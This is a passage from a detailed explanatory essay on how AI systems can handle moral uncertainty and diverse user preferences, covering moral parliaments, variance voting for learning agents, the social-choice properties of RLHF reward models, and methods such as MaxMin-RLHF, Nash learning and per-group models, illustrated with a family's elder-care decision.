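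Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, a diner who must choose between pork pie, pasta with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that pigs' welfare matters too but clams' is negligible, 10% that all animals' welfare matters, and 20% that eating pork is always forbidden. Her favourite theory recommends the pie, while the pasta is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, the only dish the 10% view permits, because no delegate objects to it strongly. This is an informed guess, since the rules do not specify how the negotiation would go.

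They also argue that a parliament is better at finding compromises. Expected choiceworthiness is a weighted sum, and among the three care arrangements discussed earlier, paid help never had the highest weighted sum when it scored 5 for comfort and 5 for work. Delegates who feared the worst outcome could agree on paid help.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have made the bargaining precise, using a solution that the mathematician John Nash devised for negotiations. In its weighted form, the solution is the option or lottery that maximises

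(CW₁ − d₁)^C₁ × (CW₂ − d₂)^C₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the scores on each theory if talks break down. Multiplying one theory's scores by ten multiplies the whole product by the same factor for every option, so scale no longer matters. If a breakdown means the worst outcome on each view, and only the care home and the spare room are available, the solution is a lottery with a 60% chance of the care home. The duty view gets a chance equal to its credence. But if a breakdown means that the more credible view decides, the duty view has nothing to threaten with and the result is simply the care home. Much of a minority's protection therefore lies in the assumption about what happens when talks fail.

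Sometimes the good at stake can be divided, so the decision needs neither a lottery nor a winner. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who split their money between charities in proportion to their credence in the theories that recommend each one. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly this way, although none of the earlier accounts of moral uncertainty supports it. A family can sometimes do something similar, for example by having the father spend two nights a week in the spare room.

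### Tiny credences and huge stakes

Raw expected choiceworthiness can give a minority view too much influence. Newberry and Ord mention a theory on which killing any animal, even an insect by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Suppose the daughter gives this theory a credence of one in a thousand, and that driving to her father's care home kills 2,000 insects over the years. The expected wrong is as great as killing two people, so by this method she should stop visiting him. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory that hardly anyone believes dominates a decision because the stakes it assigns are so large.

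Equalising the variance prevents this by giving the insect theory a thousandth of the influence, and a parliament would give it one delegate in a thousand. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that their parliament can make circular choices. With three equally credible theories, it may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and end up with a series of decisions that every theory ranks below another available series. Newberry and Ord cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that any approach to uncertainty about facts must be reckless about tiny probabilities, be too timid, or make circular choices. They think this also applies to moral uncertainty.

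### Trolley problems for a learning agent

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) was an early attempt to build such rules into agents that learn by trial and error. Philosophers usually write about choosing between whole outcomes, but a learning agent takes many small steps, so the agent in the paper learns a function Q(s, a) for each theory. This function gives the total choiceworthiness expected, under that theory, from taking step a in situation s and then following the agent's compromise policy.

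They tested two voting rules. In Nash voting, which is not the same as Nash bargaining, a separate network represents each theory and has a fixed budget to spend on votes for or against each step. The program multiplies the votes by the theory's credence and takes the step with the highest total. Each network learns to spend its budget in whatever way best serves its own theory. Variance voting removes the tactics by computing the votes directly from the scores. The agent takes the step that maximises

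C₁·(Q₁(s, a) − μ₁(s))/σ₁ + C₂·(Q₂(s, a) − μ₂(s))/σ₂ + …

where μ is the theory's average score for the steps available in that situation and σ is the square root of its variance, averaged over all the situations the agent meets. Because of that averaging, a theory has more influence in situations where more is at stake for it.

The test worlds were small grids based on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about a runaway tram. The tram will hit X people unless the agent reaches a switch that diverts it towards one bystander. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while a deontological (rule-based) theory counts only harm that the agent causes. A sensible rule should divert the tram more readily as X grows. With Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence determined the decision whatever the value of X, because saving votes had no benefit for either network. When the agent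 faced two trolley problems in a row, the networks saved some votes for the second problem, which might be graver, and X began to affect the decision. With variance voting, X affected the decision even when there was only one problem.

In a second world, the agent could push a large man in front of the tram, divert it towards two people (the added compromise), or do nothing. These options scored −1, −2 and −X on the utilitarian theory and −4, −1 and 0 on the deontological one. Under Nash voting, the agent either pushed the man or did nothing, apart from minor artefacts, while under variance voting it diverted the tram whenever its credences in the two theories were fairly close.

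Variance voting failed a third test. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that harms a great many people and scores terribly on both theories. The agent never chose it, but its presence often changed the decision from diverting the tram to doing nothing. In a simplified calculation with ten people on the track, and variances averaged over one to ten people, the agent diverts the tram if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 37%. Adding doomsday, which scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one, raises that threshold to about 78%. It inflates the utilitarian variance far more, which shrinks the utilitarian votes on every other option. A designer could delete an option that every theory rejects, but adding a theory that favours doomsday, even with slight credence, would bring it back. Nash voting did not have this problem.

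Ecoffet and Lehman also explain why they did not pick a theory at random in proportion to its credence. If a theory with 0.1% credence favours a disaster, an agent that draws a theory at random at every step will eventually cause it. The objection is stronger for a chatbot, because that theory would decide about a thousand of every million answers.

The experiments show clearly how the rules differ, but they show little about how an agent would behave outside a grid world. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once, and Nash voting was often unstable. They also set the scores by hand, and setting them is the hardest part of handling a question like the daughter's.

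### Learned scores and changing credences

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) replaced handwritten scores with learned ones. They trained three language models on examples meant to represent utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, divided each model's scores by their standard deviation, and averaged them with equal credences. On a test of everyday moral judgments, the combination matched the expected answers 82.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the separate models. The test left out dilemmas and politically divisive questions, where a method for moral uncertainty would be most useful. It also measured agreement with common sense, although the researchers used theories because common sense can be wrong. The utilitarian examples were not fully utilitarian, because the annotators had rated only the well-being of the person described. Three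 doctoral students in philosophy judged the system about as accurate as an earlier model trained on ordinary moral opinions, but none thought either would help an expert, because neither gave reasons.

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that an agent should adjust its credences to the situation, giving less weight to a theory it cannot apply reliably. In their example, a firefighting robot is in a hospital in a blockaded country. One room holds an unconscious patient, and another holds scarce insulin that could save many people if the blockade lasts. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty to save people in immediate danger. Because it has too little time to predict the blockade, it multiplies the utilitarian credence for the insulin room by a reliability factor of 0.1. It then rescales the credences to sum to 1, which gives utilitarianism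 a weight of about 0.13 for the insulin room. The weight for the patient's room stays at 0.6.

Giving each option its own credences can lead the robot to choose an option that every theory ranks lower, as Szabo and Modgil prove for a broad class of rules. In their second example, both theories rank the insulin above the patient, with scores of 1 and 0 on one theory and 4 and 3 on the other. But when each option has its own credences, the insulin's total is 2.2 and the patient's is 2.61, so the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined, and think it shows the limits of methods that ignore context.

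A simpler explanation is that the result depends on where zero is set. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores doesn't change the difference between the rooms, but the totals become 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient, so the robot saves the insulin. The proposal therefore needs scores with a meaningful zero, which many theories lack. The doubt about the blockade is also a doubt about facts, so a utilitarian robot could allow for it by lowering the insulin's expected benefit, without becoming less confident in utilitarianism.

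### From theories to groups of people

The formulas work whatever the weights represent, so groups can easily replace theories. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that credences could come from either the designer's beliefs or a survey of the people affected. Szabo and Modgil assume that a credence represents the share of people who favour a theory. Takeshita and colleagues justify their equal credences with a survey in which philosophers divided almost evenly, and they suggest that the same method could combine several models, one for each culture.

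But a credence measures how likely a view is to be true, not how many people hold it. Suppose that 40% of users hold the duty view and that the developer, after careful thought, gives it a credence of 0.05. With paid help available and each view's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, weighting by headcount favours paid help over the care home, 0.9 to 0.6, while weighting by credence favours the care home, 0.95 to 0.9. The developer has to decide which weights to use, and neither survey data nor moral argument is enough on its own to settle that choice.

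A headcount is sometimes evidence of which view is true, but even then the credence in a view should not match the share of people who hold it. If a hundred people judge independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, a 60–40 split should move someone who began undecided to a credence of about 0.98 in the majority's view, not 0.6. If most of them absorbed the view they grew up with, the split is weak evidence and the credence should barely move. Headcounts and credences also change for different reasons. A million new users from a country where adult children usually live with their parents would raise the headcount for the duty view without making it any more likely to be true.

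Another difference is that, as MacAskill and colleagues observe, one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. They give theories equal say only to avoid bias where no fact settles how the theories' scores compare. The duty view is not harmed when the welfare view outweighs it, but forty people who repeatedly get advice they consider shameful have a complaint, whether or not they are right. Equalising the variance can even work against them, because there may well be a fact about how much more one group suffers from a bad answer than another, and rescaling removes that difference from the comparison.

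Several of the rules also rely on the voters being imaginary. MacAskill and colleagues can ignore tactical voting because a theory's ranking is fixed by its content, whereas people can misreport theirs. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that their delegates never learn the lottery is a pretence, but they admit that real members of a parliament would soon notice. A company that told minority groups they had a 10% chance of prevailing, but always followed the largest group, would be deceiving them.

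A hospital kitchen serves halal and kosher meals without first estimating the probability that Islam or Judaism is true, because patients have a claim to food they can eat, and an atheist cook can recognise that claim. A daughter who believes she must take her father in has a similar claim to good advice on how to do it, even from a developer who thinks she is probably mistaken. The probability assigned to a moral view matters more when a mistake would harm someone else. If a user's family tradition holds that an old man should refuse all medicine, the number of families who agree is a poor reason for a model to help withhold medicine from a father who wants it.

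The method fits best when the user is uncertain. Szabo and Modgil imagine an assistant helping Sally choose a holiday. It reminds her that she usually insists on good-value hotels, and she replies that the carbon footprint matters more to her on this trip, since she will hardly be in the hotel. The conversation helps her decide how much weight to give each of her own values. If the daughter were in doubt, an assistant could help her weigh duty against welfare in the same way. But many people who hold the duty view are not in doubt, and an answer that hedged between their view and its rivals would express an uncertainty they do not have.

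## One shared model with a chosen rule for combining preferences

A model that knows nothing about the daughter's beliefs still has to put one arrangement first in its answer. Some outputs are also the same for everyone, such as a council's online guide to elderly care or the list of requests a model refuses. These cases support using one shared model. Because everyone gets the same output, some rule determines whose preferences prevail, and it is better to choose that rule openly than to inherit it from a training formula.

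An explicit rule also works when the model has no information about the person asking, and people who lose under it can see why and argue for a different rule. But sensible rules give different results even in a small, simple case.

### The rule inside reward learning

Suppose 100 users each place a value from 0 to 1 on three answers, which recommend a care home (A), the spare room (B) and paid help in the father's own home (C). When comparing two answers, each user picks the one they value more. Each user gives an answer one Borda point for every answer they rank below it.

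| | A: care home | C: paid help | B: spare room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each of 60 users | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Value to each of 40 users | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| First choices | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Borda points | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| Total value | 60 | 64 | 40 |
| Value to the worse-off group | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Majority vote and the Borda count both choose the care home. Adding up how much everyone values each option favours paid help, and so does judging each option only by the group that fares worse under it, because neither group minds paid help very much.

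Standard reward learning sides with the Borda count, by the theorem mentioned earlier. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, stated it for models trained on human feedback, although Halpern and colleagues trace its central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. The proof is short. With unlimited data and a free choice of scores, nudging one answer's score away from the best fit can't improve anything. Written out with calculus, that condition says that for every answer y

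average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over rivals z of P(y over z)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the Bradley-Terry curve. The right side is the answer's Borda score. The left side is the reward model's prediction of it, which rises with r(y) in the same way for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

For the 100 users, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for the care home, 0 for paid help and −0.27 for the spare room. The reward model therefore predicts that the care home beats paid help 57% of the time and the spare room 63% of the time. The true figure is 60% for both, and the fit guarantees only that the average of the two predictions is correct. If the three answers start out equally likely and β, the strength of training, is 10, the trained model recommends the care home about 93% of the time.

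Real systems depart from the theorem's assumptions in ways that make the rule harder to defend. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace split judgments with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. A 60–40 split then counts the same as unanimous agreement, and the rule becomes Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Real reward models also can't score each answer independently, because one set of parameters produces all the scores. Ge and colleagues proved that, as a result, a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of their features can rank one answer above another even when every annotator preferred the second. Every standard voting rule prevents this, though complete agreement is unlikely in practice.

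### Near-copies and insincere votes

Language models often produce the same advice in slightly different words, whereas elections rarely have near-identical candidates. Suppose the list gains a second version of the paid-help answer, with one clumsy sentence, and every user ranks it just below the original. The original gains a point from all 100 users for beating its copy, while the care home gains a point from only 60. The Borda winner therefore changes from the care home to paid help, by 200 points to 180, even though no user has changed their mind about care. Adding two clumsy copies of the spare-room answer to the original list instead would make the spare room win, with 280 points to the care home's 240.

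A copy that people like exactly as much as the original can also change the winner, because every comparison with that answer then counts twice. If 15 of the 40 had put paid help first and the spare room second, the care home would lead paid help by 120 to 115. Adding such a copy of the spare-room answer would put paid help ahead by 190 to 180.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard reward learning has this weakness in general. They also tested reward learning on the request "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model scored romance highest with the original descriptions, but scored art highest after the researchers added near-copies.

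Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer on the list. Near-copies therefore split a weight between them, and with this weighting the scores in the Paris test hardly moved. But the method needs a measure of distance between texts, and Halpern and colleagues note that somebody has to choose it. One family might see paid help in the mornings as a copy of the paid-help answer, while another might see it as a fourth arrangement. Procaccia and colleagues don't claim to know how often near-copies distort real training data.

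The Borda count also rewards people for misreporting what they want, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If 21 of the 40 users pretended to like paid help better than the spare room, paid help would beat the care home by 121 points to 120, and the 40 would get an answer worth 0.7 to them instead of 0. The 60 could try to protect the care home by ranking paid help last, but if the 40 then answered honestly, the spare room would win with 140 points, the worst result for the 60. Hired annotators who see one pair at a time probably can't plan like this, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might be able to.

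### What comparisons leave out

If everyone instead valued paid help at only 0.1, every ranking and comparison would stay the same, but its total value would fall from 64 to 10, making the care home the best answer by that measure. A rule that uses only who preferred what must choose the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any procedure that turns comparisons like these into scores, there is a population for which it puts the answers' average values in the wrong order, however much data it has.

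Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government award for students from low-income families. Training on users' comparisons removes the information, which spares most of them a moment's boredom but leaves a few unaware that they could afford college. A rule that responded more to strong feelings would fix this case, but they acknowledge that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Adding up values also assumes that one person's 0.7 means the same as another's, the same problem of scale that arose with moral theories.

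A developer can at least find out where annotators' preferences conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each answer a spread of scores instead of a single number. They used a public dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and withheld the labels showing which was which. The spread widened when the two kinds of judgment were mixed. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Scoring each reply by the bottom of its spread cut that to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This amounts to a different rule for combining preferences, which marks down any answer that some annotators would strongly reject.

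People's inconsistency also shows how strongly they feel. Someone who slightly prefers the care home will sometimes pick the other answer, while someone who feels strongly rarely will. Suppose a user picks answer y over y′ with probability σ(k·(u(y) − u(y′))), where u is the value of an answer to that user and k is how reliably people follow their own values. With k at 1, the 100 users choose paid help over the care home about 51% of the time, which agrees with the totals. With k at 10, they choose the care home 59% of the time. The pooled data therefore becomes less informative about total value as people follow their own values more reliably.

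Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value can be lost in this way. A method's distortion is the highest average value that any permitted policy could give users, divided by the average value that the method gives them, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half of what was possible. If each user supplies one comparison, then with many possible answers no method can guarantee a distortion below

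(k/2) · (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

which is about 1.08 when k is 1, 2.5 when k is 5 and 5 when k is 10.

The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. With k at 10, suppose that just under 5% of users value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value that answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. Each answer then wins half of its comparisons against any other, because the minority's consistent choices offset the majority's slight preference. The comparison data therefore don't distinguish the minority's preferred answer from the others, even though its average value is five times as high.

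Collecting more information from each person can help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of voter and how common each type is. A developer could then apply any rule it preferred, including one that prioritises the worse off. How long people take to choose is also a clue to how strongly they feel.

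Standard reward learning does worse than the unavoidable minimum. If nothing ties the trained model to its starting point, its distortion is at most the square of that minimum, or about 6.4 when k is 5, and for large k it can reach about k, twice the minimum. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, Gölz and colleagues found that distortion can grow exponentially with k. In their example, most recorded comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model almost never gives. Of the two remaining answers, one has modest value for nearly everybody and the other delights only a tiny minority. The minority's answer beats the popular one slightly more often than the modest answer does, so it earns the higher reward of the two. Training can't make the popular answer common without too much drift, so it promotes the minority's answer, which leaves the majority worse off.

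Later work makes the exponential result look much less alarming. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (including Haghtalab, who also co-wrote the earlier paper) trace it to the mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers that the starting model gives. If the two sets of answers have the same distribution and the developer caps extreme rewards, standard reward learning has the lowest possible distortion up to a constant factor. The later paper concludes that the method does not usually break down merely because users have diverse preferences. That seems right for average value, but the average can be high even if the same people lose every time.

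### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, does not use scores. It looks for a policy that no rival would beat more than half the time when both answer the same prompt and a randomly drawn person picks the better answer. In practice, developers approximate such a policy by training a model against earlier versions of itself. The method is unrelated to the Nash bargaining and Nash voting used for moral theories, apart from the mathematician's name.

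For one prompt with a fixed list of answers, this gives the same result as a voting method called maximal lotteries, which assigns each answer a probability instead of picking a single winner. The difference matters when majority preferences form a cycle. If a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The maximal lottery gives each answer a third of the time.

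Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's distortion never exceeds the lowest bound that any method can guarantee with one comparison per user. This holds whatever pairs people compared and however close the model must stay to its starting point. In pairwise comparisons, the resulting policy does not lose on average to any other permitted policy, including the one with the highest average value. Exact copies of an answer make no difference to a maximal lottery, although Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies sometimes can.

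In the 100-user example, however, the care home beats both other answers by 60 to 40, so Nash learning always recommends it. The clumsy copy of the paid-help answer no longer changes the result, but total value is 60 instead of 64 and the 40 users get nothing. The guarantee applies only to the average over the whole population and doesn't protect groups within it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) therefore examines what causes each participant's or group's loss, instead of measuring only the total.

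*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) goes further and argues that pooled training is procedurally unfair to minorities because the learning objective itself puts them at a disadvantage. But the objective counts every comparison equally, so this argument, like the earlier case for extra weight, assumes that groups rather than individuals deserve equal shares.

### Looking after the worst-off group

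Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) accept a version of that premise in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They borrow the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. Under this rule, society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Most later work on training one model for the worst-off group builds on this paper.

It begins with an argument against the single reward model. Chakraborty and colleagues define a group's alignment gap as the reward that the group would get from a policy trained for it alone, minus the reward that it gets from the policy trained on everyone's pooled comparisons. They prove a lower bound, which in simplified form is

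gap ≥ c · d · (1 − s)

where s is the group's share of the population, d measures how far its preferences differ from other people's, and c depends on the reward model's features and the penalty for drift. Small groups with unusual preferences have the largest guaranteed gap.

The paper's impossibility result shows that one reward model fitted to pooled data leaves a gap between what a group gets and what it would get if nobody else mattered. Any shared policy falls short of that standard when groups want different things. Paid help, for example, leaves the 60 users 0.4 below their favourite and the 40 users 0.3 below theirs. The result doesn't show that one model can't serve several groups. The paper's own solution is still a single policy, and its stated goal is a single model that respects diverse preferences without bias towards particular groups.

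The algorithm first learns a reward model for each group, sorting people by which reward model best predicts their choices. It then repeats two steps:

1. Find the group that gets the lowest expected reward from the current policy.
2. Train the policy a little further towards that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drift.

For the 100 users, this mostly means recommending paid help. Because a policy can mix its answers, the worse-off group does best when the model recommends paid help ten times in eleven and the care home once, which gives both groups an average of about 0.64.

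In the larger of the paper's two experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with opposing preferences. They trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two groups' preferences and tested how often it predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
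| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 |

When one group is twice the size of the other, most of the loss in accuracy has already occurred, and the reward model predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than random guessing, which would score 0.5.

The evidence for the remedy is weaker. On one pair of groups, answers from the MaxMin model beat those of the untrained starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. With a single reward model trained on a 10:1 mixture of users, the figures were 55% and 45%. But MaxMin seems to have learned from an even mixture, so the reward model trained on a 1:1 mixture is a fairer comparison, and its figures were 56% and 52%. The test used only 50 prompts, so each accounts for two percentage points. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the researchers set the algorithm to look for two groups in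 data they had built from two groups.

In their smaller experiment, on film reviews, the two groups' preferences were compatible. The majority wanted positive reviews of any length, and the minority wanted short reviews, whether positive or not, so a short, positive review satisfied everyone. The daughter's model has no such answer, since the father can't live in the spare room and a care home at once.

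Whatever the data, one problem with the worst-off rule is that it ignores how many people are in each group. Suppose a 101st user, treated as a group of one, values all three arrangements at 0 and a fourth at 0.3, and everyone else also values the fourth at 0.3. The rule would choose the fourth arrangement, with a total value of about 30, over paid help, with a total of 64.

It is also hard to identify the worst-off group. As with moral theories, adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model changes none of the model's comparisons, but it could stop that group from ever counting as the worst off. A developer has to choose each group's zero point before comparing groups, and the comparisons within each group don't determine it.

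### What has replaced it

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin served the two groups about equally well only when the minority's share was at least roughly 20%, which was its share in the original experiment. With a smaller minority, the minority's reward model had too little data to be accurate, so the policy was trained on a wrong estimate of what that group wanted.

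Their method assumes that groups have much in common. People who disagree about family duty may all prefer clear instructions and correct prices. The method learns a shared set of features from everyone's comparisons and then only a small set of weights for each group, so a minority benefits from the majority's data. On film reviews, mathematical reasoning and single-turn conversation, it improved on MaxMin's win rate by up to 20%. If the groups share nothing, it reduces to MaxMin. It also assumes that the developer knows each annotator's group or has sorted the annotators into groups beforehand.

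*APPA* (2026), designed for groups whose data stay in separate places, adjusts each group's weight during training. It reports both the average score across groups and the lowest, so readers can see how much helping the worst-off group hurt the others. Both figures use averages within each group, which can hide a minority that the model serves badly.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the most complete guarantee so far. It extends Nash learning so that every group on a list gets the same distortion bound that Nash learning gives the whole population. The groups may overlap, which makes the problem harder. A user who is both religious and under thirty, for example, belongs to two groups but can receive only one answer. The method needs one comparison per user, and the amount of data required grows only slowly with the number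 of groups. However, reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users takes about ten times as many total comparisons as for one that makes up 10%.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on real people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. Under ordinary Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning the best fixed mixture of coffees for that group would have been worth 28% more to it than what it got. Their method reduced this to 1.08. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite and the model can give it to them, the group's distortion approaches 1.

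The improvement comes from letting the answer depend on the user's groups. A single policy, trained once, can recommend the spare room to one daughter and the care home to another. This requires information about each user's groups, from their settings or past conversations. If group membership doesn't predict what people want, no method can guarantee more than the population-wide bound. The council can't use this method for its guide, because every family reads the same version, so it still needs a rule for choosing one answer.

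## A separate model or reward function for each group

Brodkey and colleagues improved on a single answer by letting the answer depend on who is asking. Developers can go further by giving each group its own reward function and training a policy on each.

For the 100 users, one model would recommend the care home to the 60 and another would recommend the spare room to the 40. Everyone would get their favourite answer, and total value would reach 100, compared with 64 for paid help, the best single answer. If the members of a group all rank the answers the same way, majority vote, the Borda count and the worst-off rule all pick the same one, so the developer's choice of rule hardly matters. Nobody has to decide whether 0.7 means as much to one group as to the other, because neither group has to give anything up.

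### Many communities under one framework

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the political case for such an arrangement in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that no single society could be best for everyone. Bader's *The framework for utopia* reconstructs the argument from a thought experiment in which everybody can create a world by imagining it, and its inhabitants can stay or imagine another and move there. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can think of another stable world they would rather live in. People with different values end up in different stable worlds, as do people who share values but weigh them differently, such as two daughters who both care about a father's comfort and about their own work.

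In real life, voluntary communities take the place of worlds. Nozick's framework is a minimal state that keeps the peace between communities and protects people's freedom to join and leave them. In a 1978 essay he noted that about 6% of Israeli adults had chosen to live in kibbutzim, which are socialist communities. A vote on how all Israelis should live would have given the 6% nothing, whereas separate communities let them and everyone else live as they wished.

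Nozick also argued that nobody knows enough to design the best society. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) quotes his view that even if one ideal pattern existed, planners would be very unlikely to find it because human relationships are so complex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* therefore interprets his framework as a discovery procedure, in which communities form, compete for members and change, and people find out what suits them by trying it.

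A community that keeps its members may still serve them badly. Bader points out that staying shows satisfaction only if members lose nothing by leaving and nobody forces them to stay. The daughter might keep using an assistant because its advice suits her, or because it holds three years of notes on her father's medicines that she can't move to another assistant.

Nozick accepted that the framework could not please everyone. Some people, whom he called imperialists, want to force everybody into their own kind of community. Under the framework they may live by their own rules but may not impose them on others. Bader explains that everyone's wishes can come true together only if each person's wishes are about their own community. Wishes about how other people live conflict with each other, and so do wishes about the framework itself, so any framework imposes its ideals on people who would prefer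 a different one. A group that wants every AI model to teach that children must take in their parents could have such a model for itself, but could not fulfil its main wish, which is for other groups' models to teach this too.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to AI in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names. They think much work on alignment assumes that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics, given enough time and information. They prefer to treat disagreement as permanent and look for ways to live with it. Building on *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), they want AI systems to behave as each setting requires, and they propose four design principles. Systems should have rich information about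 their setting. Communities should shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets. Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over them. One company could supply a general base model with fixed minimum safety limits, and other developers could adapt copies of it for particular communities.

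Unlike Nozick, Leibo and colleagues worry mainly about conflict. People may resist and distrust systems that ignore their norms, which could destabilise institutions. Nozick's framework depends on a right to leave, which is not among Leibo and colleagues' four principles.

One of their arguments for having many systems is that a system that might be talking to anybody has to be acceptable in the least forgiving setting, so it becomes bland. For example, a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant would be out of place in technical support. But the blandness comes from lacking information about the setting, as they partly acknowledge, and a single model given that information could adapt. The argument therefore supports giving models more context, and training separate models is only one way to do that.

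Leibo and colleagues also don't assume that people will come to agree even on factual questions, but they still distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from clashes between values. Anyone who builds models for separate groups needs that distinction. Two families may want different advice about where a father should live, but where he lives doesn't change the dose of heart medicine he needs. Leibo and colleagues also concede that even minimal ethical limits reflect the moral traditions of the people who design them, so those limits can be contested too.

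### Sorting people by their choices

Developers often don't know which communities their users belong to. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, look for groups in the comparisons themselves. Groups that an algorithm finds in this way are clusters. The developer chooses the number of clusters, K, and the method looks for the K reward functions that maximise

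sum over people i of [ the highest value, over the K functions, of log P(all of i's choices) ]

where P is the probability that a reward function gives to the choices that person i made. Each person therefore counts only towards the function that predicts them best. The usual way to solve such a problem is to alternate between sorting people and fitting functions:

1. Start with K different reward functions, for example by fitting each to the comparisons of one randomly chosen person.
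2. Assign every person to the function that gives their recorded choices the highest probability.
3. Refit each function to the comparisons of the people in its cluster.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until hardly anyone changes cluster.
5. Train a policy on each function.

Suppose one function gives people a 90% chance of preferring a care-home answer to a spare-room answer, and the other gives them a 10% chance. A woman makes three such comparisons and chooses the spare-room answer twice. The first function gives her choices a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, and the second gives them 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, so she joins the second cluster. Refitting then moves the second function slightly towards care homes because she chose that answer once. Each round improves the overall fit or leaves it unchanged, but the process can stop before finding the best grouping, so the result can depend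 on the starting functions.

Park and colleagues run a practical version of this loop on policies instead of reward functions, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy directly from comparisons. In each round they reassign a few randomly chosen people and take a few training steps. The method still pools everyone's comparisons within a cluster, so people who disagree with the rest of their cluster lose out as they would under a shared model.

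### How many clusters the data can support

With more clusters, each function can fit its members more closely, but there is less data to fit it with. Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons between the care home and the spare room, half from each of two groups, and wants to estimate how many people in each group prefer the care home. If the true shares are 80% and 20%, a pooled estimate will be about 50%, which is wrong by 30 percentage points for both groups. Statisticians call this bias, and collecting more data won't reduce it. Separate estimates avoid it, and their typical sampling error is only 1.8 points.

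If the true shares are 51% and 49%, pooling has a bias of one point and a sampling error of about 1.6 points. Separate estimates have no bias, but their sampling error is about 2.2 points, so they are less accurate overall. Splitting the data into ten clusters of 100 comparisons each would raise the sampling error to about 5 points.

Park and colleagues prove a bound on how much value people lose compared with the best policy for each of them. The bound has the same two parts. One grows with K and shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons. The other shrinks as K grows and depends on how far people's choices differ from those of their cluster. Because the bound is a fourth root, halving the loss from scarce data takes roughly sixteen times as many comparisons per person. To reduce the number needed, they first learn shared features from everybody's comparisons, as SharedRep-RLHF later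 did.

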